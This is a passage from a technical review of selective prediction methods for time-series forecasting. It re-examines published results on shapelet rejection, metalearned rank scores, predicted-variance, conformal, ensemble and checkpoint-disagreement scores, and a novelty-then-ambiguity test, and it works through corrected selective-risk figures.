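Z-normalization turns both 10, 11, 12 and 100, 200, 300 into −1.22, 0, 1.22, so the distance between them is zero. The distance between two normalized segments of length $q$ with correlation $\rho$ is $\sqrt{2q(1-\rho)}$, so ranking windows by their distance from a failure shape is the same as ranking them by their correlation with it.

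Z-normalization removes the level of each segment and the size of its movements. Removing the level is useful because an exchange rate may drift to values that never occurred in the validation period and still form the same patterns. Removing the size of the movements is riskier because MSE depends on it, and volatility is one of the easiest ways to predict a large MSE. If one window has the same shape as another but moves ten times as far, and the forecast scales with the input, its squared error will be a hundred times larger. After z-normalization, however, both windows are the same distance from past failures.

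Shift invariance also discards timing. With hourly data, 512 values cover about three weeks. A failure shape counts as much at the start of that period as in the last few hours before the forecast, although the recent hours usually matter more.

### Checking the published gains

The tests used one variable from each of six public datasets. Four contain measurements from electricity transformers in two Chinese counties, taken hourly in ETTh1 and ETTh2 and every 15 minutes in ETTm1 and ETTm2. The other two are Exchange Rate, which has daily values, and Traffic, which has hourly road occupancy on San Francisco freeways. Tomar and colleagues report that dropping 20% of the windows reduced MSE by an average of 22.17% for the zero-shot model and 22.62% for the fine-tuned one.

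The zero-shot average agrees with the detailed results, but the fine-tuned average does not. The six fine-tuned reductions are 13.5%, 23.9%, 18.6%, 14.1%, 37.6% and 20.5%, which average 21.4%.

A much larger problem is that these reductions come from averages in which each dropped forecast counts as zero error. Dropping 20% of the zero-shot forecasts at random confirms this, because it lowered the published MSE by 19.6% to 20.8% on every dataset.

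Dividing a published figure by the coverage, 0.8, recovers the selective risk. For ETTh1 this is 0.0439/0.8 = 0.0549, which is 4.7% higher than the 0.0524 with nothing dropped. The published figures also reveal the average error of the dropped windows: (0.0524 − 0.0439)/0.2 = 0.0425. Tomar and colleagues give neither of these numbers. The same two calculations for each dataset, with the zero-shot model, give:

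| Dataset | MSE, nothing dropped | Published MSE, 20% dropped | Selective risk (published ÷ 0.8) | Change | MSE of dropped windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.0524 | 0.0439 | 0.0549 | +4.7% | 0.0425 |
| ETTh2 | 0.1306 | 0.1002 | 0.1253 | −4.1% | 0.1520 |
| ETTm1 | 0.0275 | 0.0221 | 0.0276 | +0.5% | 0.0270 |
| ETTm2 | 0.0765 | 0.0644 | 0.0805 | +5.2% | 0.0605 |
| Exchange Rate | 0.0790 | 0.0492 | 0.0615 | −22.2% | 0.1490 |
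| Traffic | 0.1766 | 0.1407 | 0.1759 | −0.4% | 0.1795 |
| Average change | | | | −2.7% | |

The average gain of about 3% depends on one dataset, Exchange Rate. Without it, the average selective risk rises by 1.2%. On Exchange Rate, the dropped windows had more than twice the error of the kept ones, which is what a good rejection score should achieve. On ETTh1 and ETTm2, the method dropped windows that were easier than average.

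Tomar and colleagues also compare their method with random dropping, which is a sound comparison because both sides contain the same zeros. They highlight the best case, Exchange Rate, where their method's error was 21.41% lower than that of random dropping. For the fine-tuned model, they say random dropping was slightly better on two datasets. Its error was 8% lower on ETTh1 and 7% lower on ETTm2.

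The paper reports the other four datasets as successes for the fine-tuned model, but the success on ETTm1 is doubtful. There, random dropping reduced the published error by only 16%, to 0.0221, instead of the expected 20%. A full 20% reduction would have given 0.0211, which is lower than the shapelet method's 0.0215.

### Dropping more windows

An appendix varies the share of dropped windows from 10% to 50%, using the fine-tuned model. Tomar and colleagues observe that the MSE falls steadily on all six datasets as the share increases. Zero-counted error would do that under almost any rule. Dividing each figure by its own coverage gives a different picture:

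| Dataset | Nothing dropped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.0512 | 0.0536 | 0.0553 | 0.0571 | 0.0573 | 0.0624 |
| ETTh2 | 0.1304 | 0.1251 | 0.1240 | 0.1246 | 0.1263 | 0.1308 |
| ETTm1 | 0.0264 | 0.0281 | 0.0269 | 0.0279 | 0.0275 | 0.0266 |
| ETTm2 | 0.0646 | 0.0674 | 0.0694 | 0.0691 | 0.0688 | 0.0682 |
| Exchange Rate | 0.0776 | 0.0691 | 0.0605 | 0.0536 | 0.0488 | 0.0532 |
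| Traffic | 0.1173 | 0.1146 | 0.1166 | 0.1124 | 0.1115 | 0.1134 |

On ETTh1, the error on the remaining forecasts rises each time more are dropped. With half of them dropped, it is 0.0624, which is 22% worse than issuing every forecast. The published figure is 0.0312, which appears to be a 39% reduction, but it must be divided by the fraction of forecasts kept (0.5) to give the error on those forecasts. On Exchange Rate, the error is 37% lower when 40% of forecasts are dropped, but it rises somewhat when more are dropped. The error on Traffic falls by between 1% and 5%, and the small improvement on ETTh2 is gone by the time half the forecasts are dropped.

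The results also depend on how extreme an error must be to count as a failure. Tomar and colleagues repeated the 20% test on Exchange Rate and ETTh2 with thresholds of 1, 1.5, 2.5 and 3 standard deviations above the mean. Lower thresholds gave more varied shapes, including both upward and downward trends, while higher ones left fewer failed windows to learn from. Two standard deviations, the setting in the main results, gave the lowest test error on both datasets. After division by 0.8, the gain on Exchange Rate is 22% at two standard deviations and 15% to 18% at the other thresholds. On ETTh2, it is 5% at two standard deviations and 0.3% to 3% at the others. The error does not steadily rise or fall as the threshold increases, so differences of two or three percentage points may be noise.

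The test periods are also short compared with the horizon. According to *MixBench-TS* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, the standard split for such datasets reserves four months of test data for the ETT series and the last 20% of the record for most others. If Tomar and colleagues used this split, the Exchange Rate test period has about 1,500 days, enough for only 15 separate horizons of 96 days. ETTh1 and ETTh2, which are hourly, each have 30 separate horizons of 96 hours. Changes of 5% in either direction could therefore easily be chance. Even the large Exchange Rate gain may rest on a few episodes, since the peaks that the method removed in the error plot all fall in 2016. The study averages over three random seeds, but this doesn't add any new test periods.

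### Why the shapes missed some errors

On ETTh1, the shapes matched the windows behind the first two error peaks but not those behind the peaks at the start and end of January 2018. Tomar and colleagues think this is most likely because the data shifted between the validation and test sets, introducing patterns that were not among the shapes learned earlier. They propose updating the shapes over time.

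A shift could explain the missed peaks, but it doesn't fully explain the result on ETTh1. If the distances were unrelated to error, the method would drop about a fifth of the bad windows by luck and match random dropping on average. It did worse, so in this test period the ordinary windows resembled the failure shapes more closely than the bad windows did. That may be chance, given so few separate horizons. The same result would also be likely if some of the shapes were common, harmless patterns, or if the matching windows had the right shape but small movements.

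A large shift between the validation and test data does not always harm the method. The shapes were still useful on Exchange Rate, where the zero-shot model's average error was 0.4506 on the validation data and 0.0790 on the test data.

The shapes are also mismatched to the fine-tuned model because they come from the zero-shot model's failures. Fine-tuning may fix some of those failures and cause new ones. On ETTh1 and ETTm2, dropping 20% of the windows raised the selective risk by about 8% and 7% after fine-tuning, compared with 5% on each for the zero-shot model.

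### Learning from good and bad forecasts

Metalearning here means training one model, the metamodel, to predict how well another will perform. Because the metamodel is trained on both accurate and failed forecasts, it can learn which input properties distinguish them.

Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-learning and Data Augmentation for Stress Testing Forecasting Models*, first applied the idea to whole series. They summarized the history of each of 49,794 monthly series in 42 statistics and labeled a series 1 if the forecasting model's error on its last twelve months exceeded a threshold. Because large errors were rare, they created artificial examples by interpolating between real ones, and then trained a classifier to predict the label. The classifier estimated the probability that the model would perform badly on a given series, and a user could defer the forecast if that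 probability was high. Because there was only one probability per series, a user couldn't use it to choose which months to skip.

The 2026 method scores each forecast origin separately and replaces the yes-or-no label with a rank. Inácio and colleagues first collect errors with a rolling-origin procedure. At each origin, they train the forecasting model on all the data up to that point, forecast the next six months or four quarters, and calculate the sMAPE. They then move the origin forward and repeat, using only origins in the second half of each series so that the model always has enough history. They do this for two neural networks: NHITS, which combines patterns at several time scales, and KAN, whose connections are adjustable curves instead of single weights.

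They then convert each error into a rank within its own series. If $T_i$ is the set of origins in series $i$ and $e_{i,t}$ is the error at origin $t$, the rank is

$$u_{i,t}=\frac{\#\{j\in T_i: j\ne t,\ e_{i,j}<e_{i,t}\}}{|T_i|+1}.$$

The numerator is the number of other windows in the same series with smaller errors. If a series has four windows with errors of 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, their ranks are 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6.

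The metamodel's input is a description of the recent values (twelve for monthly data, eight for quarterly data) and does not include the forecast. TSFEL, a software library, turns these values into statistical, temporal and spectral features, such as how much they vary, how steeply they rise and how regularly they repeat. Eight quarterly values allow only a crude measure of regular cycles.

CatBoost then learns to predict the rank from the features. It builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Inácio and colleagues tried 30 random combinations of settings and judged them by cross-validation. They kept all windows of a series in the same group so that the metamodel couldn't do well on a held-out window just by recognizing the series.

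For a new window, the system computes the features, predicts the rank and drops the window if the prediction reaches a cut-off. The cut-off doesn't translate directly into a percentage of windows dropped, because the highest possible rank in a series with $n$ windows is $(n-1)/(n+1)$. The M1 quarterly collection has about nine windows per series, so the worst window of a typical series has a rank of only 0.8, and a cut-off of 0.9 would drop nothing even if the predictions were perfect. Imperfect predictions also tend to bunch around the middle. It is better to set the cut-off from the predictions for earlier windows, as Inácio and colleagues did when they simulated the system in use.

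### What ranks keep and lose

Ranks help the metamodel transfer because they mean the same thing in every dataset. With KAN, the average sMAPE was 0.143 on the M1 quarterly series and 0.272 on quarterly tourism series, so an error of 0.2 would be worse than average in the first collection and better than average in the second. A metamodel trained on raw errors would partly learn which series in its source data are hard to forecast, which may be useless elsewhere. Training on ranks makes it learn what distinguishes the times when a series is forecast badly from the times when it is forecast well.

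The ranks are also evenly spread by design, so training no longer needs artificial examples of rare failures. The prediction works for any rejection rate, whereas the 2024 label required deciding what counted as a "large" error before training.

Ranking errors within each series discards their size. Suppose an easy series has errors of 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, and a hard one has errors of 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. Both have ranks of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The average error over all eight windows is 19.25%. A metamodel that predicted every rank perfectly would drop the worst window of each series, the 5% and the 50%, and leave an average of 16.5%. The oracle would drop the 40% and the 50% and leave 10.7%. Predicting the ranks perfectly therefore achieves only about a third of the oracle's reduction in average error.

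Inácio and colleagues compare their method with an oracle that compares errors across all series, so even a perfect metamodel of this kind could perform worse than the oracle. Dividing each error by the average error for its series would remove differences in scale between series and keep the relative sizes of errors within each series, but a few extreme errors could then dominate the training.

Using ranks spreads the dropped forecasts more evenly across series. In the example, it drops one forecast in four from each series, while the oracle drops two from the hard series and none from the other. A planner who needs some forecasts for every product may prefer ranks, even though the average error is higher.

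The features depend more on scale than the ranks do. Inácio and colleagues say that the features describe local patterns, not absolute values, but their 2024 paper lists the mean and standard deviation among the statistics that tools such as TSFEL compute, and both depend on the units of the series unless someone rescales it first. This dependence may make transfer harder when a new dataset has much larger or smaller values, but it also lets the metamodel use the size of recent movements, which the shapelet distance discards.

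### Ranking quality on familiar and new data

Inácio and colleagues tested the ranking on three long-standing collections of series: M1 and M3, from forecasting competitions, and Tourism. Spearman's rank correlation between predicted and actual ranks was between 0.71 and 0.90 on the last windows of the same series that supplied the training data. The correlation was highest for M3's monthly series, which also make up the largest collection.

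They then took the metamodels trained on M3 to M1, and those trained on M1 to Tourism. In the zero-shot test, they applied each metamodel unchanged. In the adapted test, they first trained it further on 30% of the forecast origins in the new collection, all earlier than the test windows. Inácio and colleagues obtained these correlations, with the better result of the two networks for each collection:

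| Source → target | Zero-shot | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| M3 → M1, monthly | 0.628 | 0.820 |
| M3 → M1, quarterly | 0.529 | 0.755 |
| M1 → Tourism, monthly | 0.559 | 0.741 |
| M1 → Tourism, quarterly | 0.544 | 0.764 |

As a rough calculation, suppose that scores and errors are related like two correlated normal variables, and that a rule drops the fifth of windows with the highest scores. With the average zero-shot correlation, just under half of the dropped windows would be among the fifth with the largest errors. With the average correlation after adaptation, just over 60% would be, compared with 20% if windows were dropped at random.

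The zero-shot metamodel has learned something general about difficulty, but it is only slightly better than simpler scores. The score based on how much the size of the forecaster's recent errors has varied needs no training. For NHITS forecasts on M1 quarterly data, it had a correlation of 0.537, slightly better than the metamodel's best zero-shot result. It also beat the zero-shot metamodel for KAN forecasts on monthly tourism data, but it did much worse on quarterly tourism data, with correlations of 0.255 and 0.287.

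The simple score requires recent errors from the new series, while the zero-shot metamodel can score a window as soon as a dozen monthly values exist. Someone who has collected errors can either calculate the simple score or adapt the metamodel, and adaptation gave clearly better rankings. It also brought the risk-coverage curve closer to the oracle's in every case, and dropping windows by the adapted scores lowered the average sMAPE on every collection.

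Collecting those errors with the rolling-origin procedure requires retraining the forecaster at each origin. For the monthly tourism data, 30% of the origins is about 5,300 windows. For the M1 quarterly data, it is only about 550, or fewer than three per series.

Inácio and colleagues warn that the method depends on how well the training windows represent the new data, and that it is less reliable on short series. They also point out that it estimates relative risk rather than a calibrated probability of a large error. A predicted rank of 0.8 might mean an error of 5% in one series and 50% in another, so a user can't compare it with a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for each dropped forecast. The experiments also don't compare the method with shapelets, since every learned or calculated alternative they include relies on the forecaster's recent errors.

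The results were similar for both networks, which Inácio and colleagues take as a sign that the method does not depend on the forecasting model. The similarity also suggests that the metamodel mainly flags windows that are hard to forecast with any method. If so, a naive forecast would probably do badly on the same windows and be a poor fallback for the ones the system drops.

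## Scores from the model's uncertainty and from unfamiliar inputs

Shapelets and metamodels score a window from its recent history. A rejection score can also come from the forecasting model itself, which may return a variance or a range along with each forecast. Alternatively, a user can run several versions of the model and measure how much their forecasts differ. The usual scores for one future step are:

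| Score | Formula | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted variance | $\hat\sigma^2(x)$ | one more output |
| Quantile width | $\hat q_{0.95}(x)-\hat q_{0.05}(x)$ | two more outputs |
| Conformal width, standard | $2Q$ | errors on earlier windows |
| Conformal width, adaptive | $2Q\,u(x)$ | the same, plus a difficulty estimate $u(x)$ |
| Monte Carlo dropout | standard deviation of $S$ randomized forecasts | $S$ runs per forecast |
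| Ensemble disagreement | variance of the forecasts of $M$ models | $M$ training runs, $M$ runs per forecast |
| Checkpoint disagreement | weighted distance of $T$ earlier forecasts from the final one | $T$ saved copies, $T$ runs per forecast |

For a whole horizon, the user adds up the scores of the individual steps.

### Predicting the variance

A network can have two outputs for each step, the forecast $f(x)$ and a variance $\hat\sigma^2(x)$. The standard way to train both is to minimize the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which for an outcome $y$ is, up to a constant,

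$$\frac12\log\hat\sigma^2(x)+\frac{(y-f(x))^2}{2\hat\sigma^2(x)}.$$

A higher predicted variance increases the logarithm in the loss but shrinks the fraction. For a given input, the average loss is lowest when $\hat\sigma^2(x)$ equals the average squared error. The output, although called a variance, therefore estimates the conditional risk $r(x)$, including any squared bias. A rule for lowering MSE needs exactly this quantity. The estimate is good only if new windows resemble the training data and the network has not overfitted.

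*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated a flaw in this loss by training a network to fit a sine wave with very little noise. After ten million updates, the network still fitted part of the curve badly. A network trained with MSE instead reached the best possible fit in about 100,000 updates.

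This happens because the gradient of the Gaussian loss with respect to the forecast is $(f(x)-y)/\hat\sigma^2(x)$, which divides each training case's error by its predicted variance. Suppose a well-fitted case has an error of 0.1 and a predicted variance of 0.01, while a badly fitted case has an error of 1 and a predicted variance of 1. Their gradients are 10 and 1, so training concentrates on the case that is already accurate. Under MSE, the gradients would be proportional to the errors, 0.1 and 1. The imbalance reinforces itself because badly fitted cases keep their large errors, which keep their predicted variance high and their gradients small.

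Seitzer and colleagues' remedy, β-NLL, multiplies the loss for each case by $\hat\sigma^{2\beta}(x)$ and treats this factor as a constant when calculating gradients. The pull becomes

$$\frac{f(x)-y}{\hat\sigma^{\,2-2\beta}(x)}.$$

Setting β to 0 gives the Gaussian loss, and setting it to 1 gives the same pull as MSE. At β = 0.5, both cases in the example have a pull of 1. Seitzer and colleagues found that this value generally gave the best balance between accurate forecasts and accurate variances.

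The flaw can go unnoticed in selective prediction because the rejection score can still be good. If a network fits some windows badly and predicts a high variance for them, a threshold will correctly drop them, but better training might have made those forecasts usable. On a dataset of moving objects, Seitzer and colleagues found that the cases with high predicted variance under the Gaussian loss were the most important to model, because they contained the physical interactions.

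Stradiotti and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, which processes a series one value at a time, with β-NLL (β = 0.5). They added up the predicted variances over the horizon and dropped the windows with the largest sums. They compared this score with adaptive conformal width, quantile width and Monte Carlo dropout on 24 datasets, with target coverages from 70% to 95%. The variance score had the lowest selective risk on 22 datasets. On average, its risk was 14% lower than that of either interval width and 19% lower than that of dropout.

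Some of that advantage may come from differences other than the quality of the variance estimates. Each method trained its own network with its own loss, so the forecasts differed as well as the scores. The alternatives also added up widths or standard deviations, whereas MSE depends on the sum of variances. Suppose one window has standard deviations of 1 and 8 over two steps, and another has 5 and 5. The standard deviations sum to 9 and 10, so a rule that adds them drops the second window. But the variances sum to 65 and 50, so the first window has the higher expected squared error. Squaring each standard deviation before adding would have removed this disadvantage.

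### Adding a variance estimate to an existing forecaster

A forecaster without a variance output can get one from a separate model. The plug-in rule of Denis and colleagues estimates the conditional mean and variance from data and rejects a fixed share $\varepsilon$ of cases:

1. Fit a forecaster $\hat f$ to data with known outcomes.
2. Calculate its squared errors on those data, then fit a second model $\hat\sigma^2$ that predicts the squared error from the input.
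3. Calculate $\hat\sigma^2$ for $N$ other inputs, whose outcomes may be unknown. Let $\hat F(v)$ be the share of these values that are at most $v$.
4. Issue the forecast for a new input $x$ if $\hat F(\hat\sigma^2(x))\le 1-\varepsilon$.

With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the system drops a case if its predicted squared error would put it in the top fifth of the $N$ inputs.

Any regression method can do both estimates. Denis and colleagues work out the details for k-nearest neighbors (kNN), which averages over the $k$ past inputs closest to $x$. If $X_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th closest input and $Y_{(i)}$ its outcome, then

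$$\hat f(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}Y_{(i)},\qquad \hat\sigma^2(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(Y_{(i)}-\hat f(X_{(i)})\big)^2.$$

The forecast is the average outcome of similar past cases, and the score is the forecaster's average squared error on those cases. Many new inputs match the same past cases and therefore get the same score, so the method adds a tiny random number to each score to break ties.

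Step 3 can use unlabeled inputs because the threshold depends only on how common each score is. Forecasters can therefore set the threshold on recent windows before their outcomes arrive, so it can be more up to date than the variance model. Denis and colleagues show that the expected gap between the requested and realized rejection rates is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt N$, so quadrupling the number of inputs halves the bound. Their proof assumes independent inputs, however, and overlapping windows contain less information than the same number of independent ones.

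They also prove that the rule approaches the ideal one as the data grow, provided that both estimates approach their true values. With kNN, this can take a lot of data. If an input has $d$ values and there are $n$ labeled cases, the part of their bound that comes from the forecaster shrinks like $n^{-2/(d+2)}$. With twelve monthly values as input, $d=12$ and the rate is $n^{-1/7}$, so halving that part takes $2^7=128$ times as many labeled cases. With hundreds of past values, kNN is practical only if the history is first reduced to a few features.

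Denis and colleagues tested the rule on two small datasets that are not time series. On measurements of noise from aircraft wings, rejecting 50% of cases roughly halved the error of random forests, which average many decision trees. But on toxicity data, a support vector machine's error did not fall steadily as the rule rejected more cases. They suspected a poor variance estimate, so they kept the same predictions and took the variance estimate from a random forest. The error then fell as expected. A rejection score can therefore fail even when the forecaster is sound, and replacing only the score may fix the problem.

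A large neural forecaster may fit its training data so closely that the errors in step 2 are close to zero everywhere. In that case, the variance model should learn from errors on windows left out of the forecaster's training data.

### Why standard conformal intervals cannot rank windows

Quantile forecasting estimates the two ends of an interval directly. To estimate the quantile $q$ of the outcome, training minimizes the pinball loss:

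$$\ell_q(y,\hat q)=\max\{\,q\,(y-\hat q),\;(q-1)(y-\hat q)\,\}.$$

For $q=0.95$, the loss is 9.5 when the outcome is 10 units above the estimate and 0.5 when it is 10 units below. Training therefore raises the estimate until about 5% of outcomes lie above it. A second output for $q=0.05$ gives the lower end of the range, and the distance between the two estimates is the rejection score.

Stradiotti and colleagues note that quantile networks are prone to overfitting and to crossing, where the lower estimate ends up above the upper one. Crossing makes the interval's width negative, so a rule that drops wide intervals would treat that window as the safest. The extreme quantiles are also hard to estimate because few outcomes lie near them.

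Conformal prediction builds intervals from a forecaster's past errors. In the standard version, the user calculates the absolute errors on earlier windows that the forecaster did not train on, and sets $Q$ to a high percentile of them. The interval for a new forecast $f(x)$ is $f(x)\pm Q$. If 90% of the earlier errors were at most 12, every new forecast gets a range of plus or minus 12.

Every window therefore has the same width, 24, so a threshold on width would keep all windows or none. With a longer horizon, each step can have its own $Q$, but the total width is still the same for every window. The intervals may contain the outcome as often as intended on average, but they give no information about which windows are risky.

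The adaptive version divides each past error by a difficulty estimate $u(x)$ before taking the percentile $Q$. The interval becomes $f(x)\pm Q\,u(x)$, so harder windows get wider intervals. For a single forecast step, $Q$ is the same for every window, so ranking windows by interval width gives the same order as ranking them by $u(x)$. The conformal step can therefore correct the size of the intervals but not the order of the windows. Conformal methods can also help control the threshold.

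### Disagreement between models

Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training to limit overfitting. In Monte Carlo dropout, dropout stays on after training, and the network runs on the same input many times. The standard deviation of the resulting forecasts is the score. Stradiotti and colleagues switched off 10% of units at a time and used 100 runs per window. This method needs only one trained network, but it multiplies the computation needed for each forecast.

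An ensemble consists of $M$ networks that start from different random weights. If $f_m(x)$ is the forecast of network $m$ and $\bar f(x)$ the average forecast, the disagreement is

$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(f_m(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2.$$

Both methods measure how strongly the forecast depends on the details of the network. This dependence can be large where training data are scarce, but it can be close to zero even when the outcome is very noisy. Suppose every network correctly learns that two products each sell 100 units a day on average, but the standard deviation of daily sales is 2 for the first product and 40 for the second. The networks agree on both forecasts, so both products get the same score, although the squared error will be 400 times larger for the second.

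If each network also predicts a variance, the user can add the average of those variances to the disagreement:

$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\hat\sigma_m^2(x)+\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(f_m(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2.$$

This score covers both noise in the outcome and differences between networks, though it still costs $M$ training runs.

Rubi and Katz (2026) found in *Selective Prediction Intervals* that disagreement between an ensemble's networks was a weak score on its own. They trained ensembles of five networks on 20 regression tasks, most of them using tabular data and none a forecasting benchmark. On 18 of the 20 tasks, dropping the cases with the most disagreement left larger errors, over the range of coverages tested, than dropping the cases with the widest intervals from the same ensemble.

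### Disagreement with earlier checkpoints

Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics*, get several forecasts from one training run. Developers often save copies of a network, known as checkpoints, while it trains. Easy cases tend to settle early in training, so a forecast that keeps changing until late may be unreliable. If $f_{t,j}(x)$ is the forecast of checkpoint $t$ for step $j$, and $T$ is the final checkpoint, the score is

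$$s(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\frac tT\Big)^{k}\sum_{j=1}^{h}\big|f_{t,j}(x)-f_{T,j}(x)\big|.$$

The exponent $k$ gives more weight to changes late in training. Suppose four successive checkpoints forecast 80, 95, 99 and 100 for one window, and 101, 96, 105 and 100 for another. With equal weights, the first window scores 26 and the second 10, so the first forecast looks worse even though it settles steadily. With $k=2$, the scores are 3.1 and 3.9, and the second forecast looks worse because it still changes late in training.

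The method needs no change to training and works on any model whose developers saved checkpoints, but it requires storing the checkpoints and making a forecast with each one. In image classification, Rabanser and colleagues found that ten checkpoints were enough for dropping at most 30% to 50% of cases. An ensemble of ten networks takes as much computation to run as ten checkpoints of a single model, but ten times as much to train.

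Their time-series experiment used the hospital series in a public dataset and series from the M4 forecasting competition, recorded at several intervals such as hourly and daily. They trained DeepAR, a recurrent network that predicts a probability distribution, for 200 passes over the data. They compared checkpoint disagreement with deep ensembles and with the uncertainty of a Student-t distribution that the network predicted.

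Checkpoint disagreement performed about as well as ensembles, and better at low coverage, while the predicted distribution gave no meaningful signal. Rabanser and colleagues show these results only as curves, without numerical values, so the size of any gain is unclear.

The curves also measure something other than the accuracy of point forecasts. The error measure is the mean scaled interval score (MSIS). For an interval from $l_j$ to $u_j$ that should miss a share $\alpha$ of outcomes, it is

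$$\text{MSIS}=\frac{\frac1h\sum_{j=1}^{h}\Big[(u_j-l_j)+\frac2\alpha\max(l_j-y_j,0)+\frac2\alpha\max(y_j-u_j,0)\Big]}{\text{average error of the seasonal naive forecast on the history}}.$$

A system can improve its MSIS by keeping windows with narrow, well-placed intervals, even if its MAE or MSE doesn't improve by a similar amount. MSIS also includes a division that makes it independent of a series' units. The formula for checkpoint disagreement has no such division, so unless the user rescales the forecasts first, a series with values in the millions will usually get a higher disagreement score than one with values in the tens.

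Rabanser and colleagues set their thresholds on the test data. This is enough to compare rankings, but it doesn't show that a working system would keep the requested share of forecasts. They found no significant difference when they set thresholds on separate validation data, but only on images, where the validation and test cases came from the same distribution. Time series often drift between the validation and test periods.

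The Student-t distribution was useless, which is hard to reconcile with Stradiotti and colleagues' finding that a predicted variance was the best of four scores. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that poor calibration caused a similar failure in their regression tests. But making every standard deviation too small by the same factor would not change the ranking, so the network must have ranked the forecasts poorly. Stradiotti and colleagues used β-NLL, whereas the Student-t network used an ordinary likelihood. That may explain the difference, but the networks, datasets and error measures also differed.

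### Narrow but wrong

Suppose a shop sells about 100 units a day, with a standard deviation of 3. A competitor closes, and average sales rise to 130 with the same standard deviation. The forecasting model, whose training data predate the change, now predicts 110 and still gives a standard deviation of 3. The model's expected squared error is 9, but the true expected squared error is 20² + 3² = 409. A threshold on predicted variance would classify this forecast as safe.

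The other scores can fail in the same way. The networks in an ensemble learned from the same old sales, so they may all predict 110. Dropout and earlier checkpoints may also give almost the same forecast. Conformal intervals stay narrow if they are computed from errors made before the change. Inácio and colleagues argue against equating uncertainty with forecasting risk because intervals can be narrow in a regime that the model consistently gets wrong, and wide intervals don't always come with large errors.

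In a related test, Rubi and Katz calculated the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a wider interval than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 means width is no better than guessing. On 18 tables of data, the median was 0.72 when failure meant a large error in the point prediction, but 0.38 when it meant an outcome outside the interval. Wide intervals are more likely to contain the outcome, so the misses were concentrated among narrow ones. Their models always place the point prediction inside the interval, so when the interval also contains the outcome, the error can't exceed the interval's width. This gives width a built-in advantage at predicting point errors in these tests.

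Rubi and Katz also looked for inputs that resembled a shift. For each dataset, they took the variable most closely related to the actual errors and treated the fifth of cases with the highest values as the shifted group. With a rule that kept about 70% of cases overall, ranking by interval width raised the rejection rate in this group by a median of 4.6 percentage points. Ranking by ensemble disagreement raised it by 13 to 17 points, depending on whether disagreement was measured between the predictions or the ends of the intervals. So an ensemble may be better at flagging unfamiliar cases even when it ranks ordinary errors poorly. The evidence is limited because they used the errors to choose the groups.

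Stradiotti and colleagues assigned whole series to training and test sets at random, so their experiments provide little evidence about such changes. They describe their method as handling ambiguity and leave novelty to future work.

In the shop example, daily sales of 130 would stand out from the training data, so a test for unfamiliar inputs could catch the problem. Large errors on recent forecasts would also reveal it after a few days. But if sales have been normal and the competitor closes tomorrow, no score that uses only past sales can detect the change in advance.

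### Testing for novelty, then ambiguity

Feng and colleagues first test whether a window is unfamiliar. They use a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses each window into a few numbers and a decoder tries to rebuild the window from them. Training minimizes

$$\mathbb E_{q(z\mid x)}\big[-\log p(x\mid z)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where $z$ is the compressed code. The first part penalizes poor reconstruction. The second, a measure of the difference between two distributions, pulls the codes towards a standard normal distribution.

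They then calculate the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the codes for the training data. If $m(x)$ is the average code for a new window, its Mahalanobis distance from the training data is

$$D(x)=\sqrt{(m(x)-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(m(x)-\mu)}.$$

This distance accounts for how much each part of the code normally varies. If two uncorrelated parts have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a shift of 5 gives a distance of 5 in the first part and 0.5 in the second. The system drops a window if $D(x)$ exceeds a threshold.

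The test needs an extra network but no change to the forecaster. It can miss unfamiliar windows because the encoder was trained only on familiar ones and may give both similar codes.

Windows that pass go on to the ambiguity test, which is meant to drop those with a high error variance. Feng and colleagues start from $N$ training errors with standard deviation $s$. The standard error is $s/\sqrt N$, and the width of a confidence interval is

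$$W=2t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt N},$$

where $t$ is a constant from the Student-t distribution. They conclude that the variance equals $(W/2t)^2$ and drop a window when its variance exceeds that amount. But $W/2t$ is the standard error, so $(W/2t)^2$ is $s^2/N$. The correct equation is

$$s^2=N\left(\frac{W}{2t}\right)^2.$$

Because of the missing $N$, the variance exceeds the threshold for any $N$ above 1, and the system drops every window. With $N=100$ and $s=2$, for example, the variance is 4 and the threshold is 0.04. Restoring the $N$ makes the two sides equal, so the system drops none. The rule can work only if the user chooses the maximum width $W$ separately. Even then, a confidence interval for an average is the wrong interval, because it shrinks as $N$ grows while the error of the next forecast does not.

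A more basic problem is that the variance formula combines all the training errors into one number. Like the standard conformal width, this number is the same for every window, so it can't be used to rank them. Feng and colleagues assume that the model's uncertainty "or other internal metrics" can supply a variance for a new window, but give no formula for it. They also mention a "rejector" with a default threshold of 0.5, so the working system may use a separate trained score, and it can't be reproduced from their equations alone.

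Their guarantee of doing no worse than random dropping assumes that the system selects forecasts at least as well as chance, so the guarantee doesn't fill this gap.

### Gains from dropping 10% of windows

The experiments can still show whether the system works, whatever the faults in its derivation. Feng and colleagues applied it to three forecasting networks, TimeXer, PAttn and Autoformer, with horizons of 96 to 720 steps and a rejection rate of 10%. The errors are averages over the windows kept, so they need no correction for zeros. These are the reported MAE values for TimeXer at 96 steps, with the percentage changes at all four horizons:

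| Dataset | Nothing dropped, 96 steps | 10% dropped, 96 steps | Change, 96 | Change, 192 | Change, 336 | Change, 720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTm2 | 0.1686 | 0.1438 | −14.7% | −14.4% | −10.8% | −12.1% |
| ETTh1 | 0.3942 | 0.3897 | −1.1% | −4.1% | −6.8% | −3.6% |
| ETTh2 | 0.2888 | 0.2806 | −2.8% | −3.5% | −1.9% | −2.8% |
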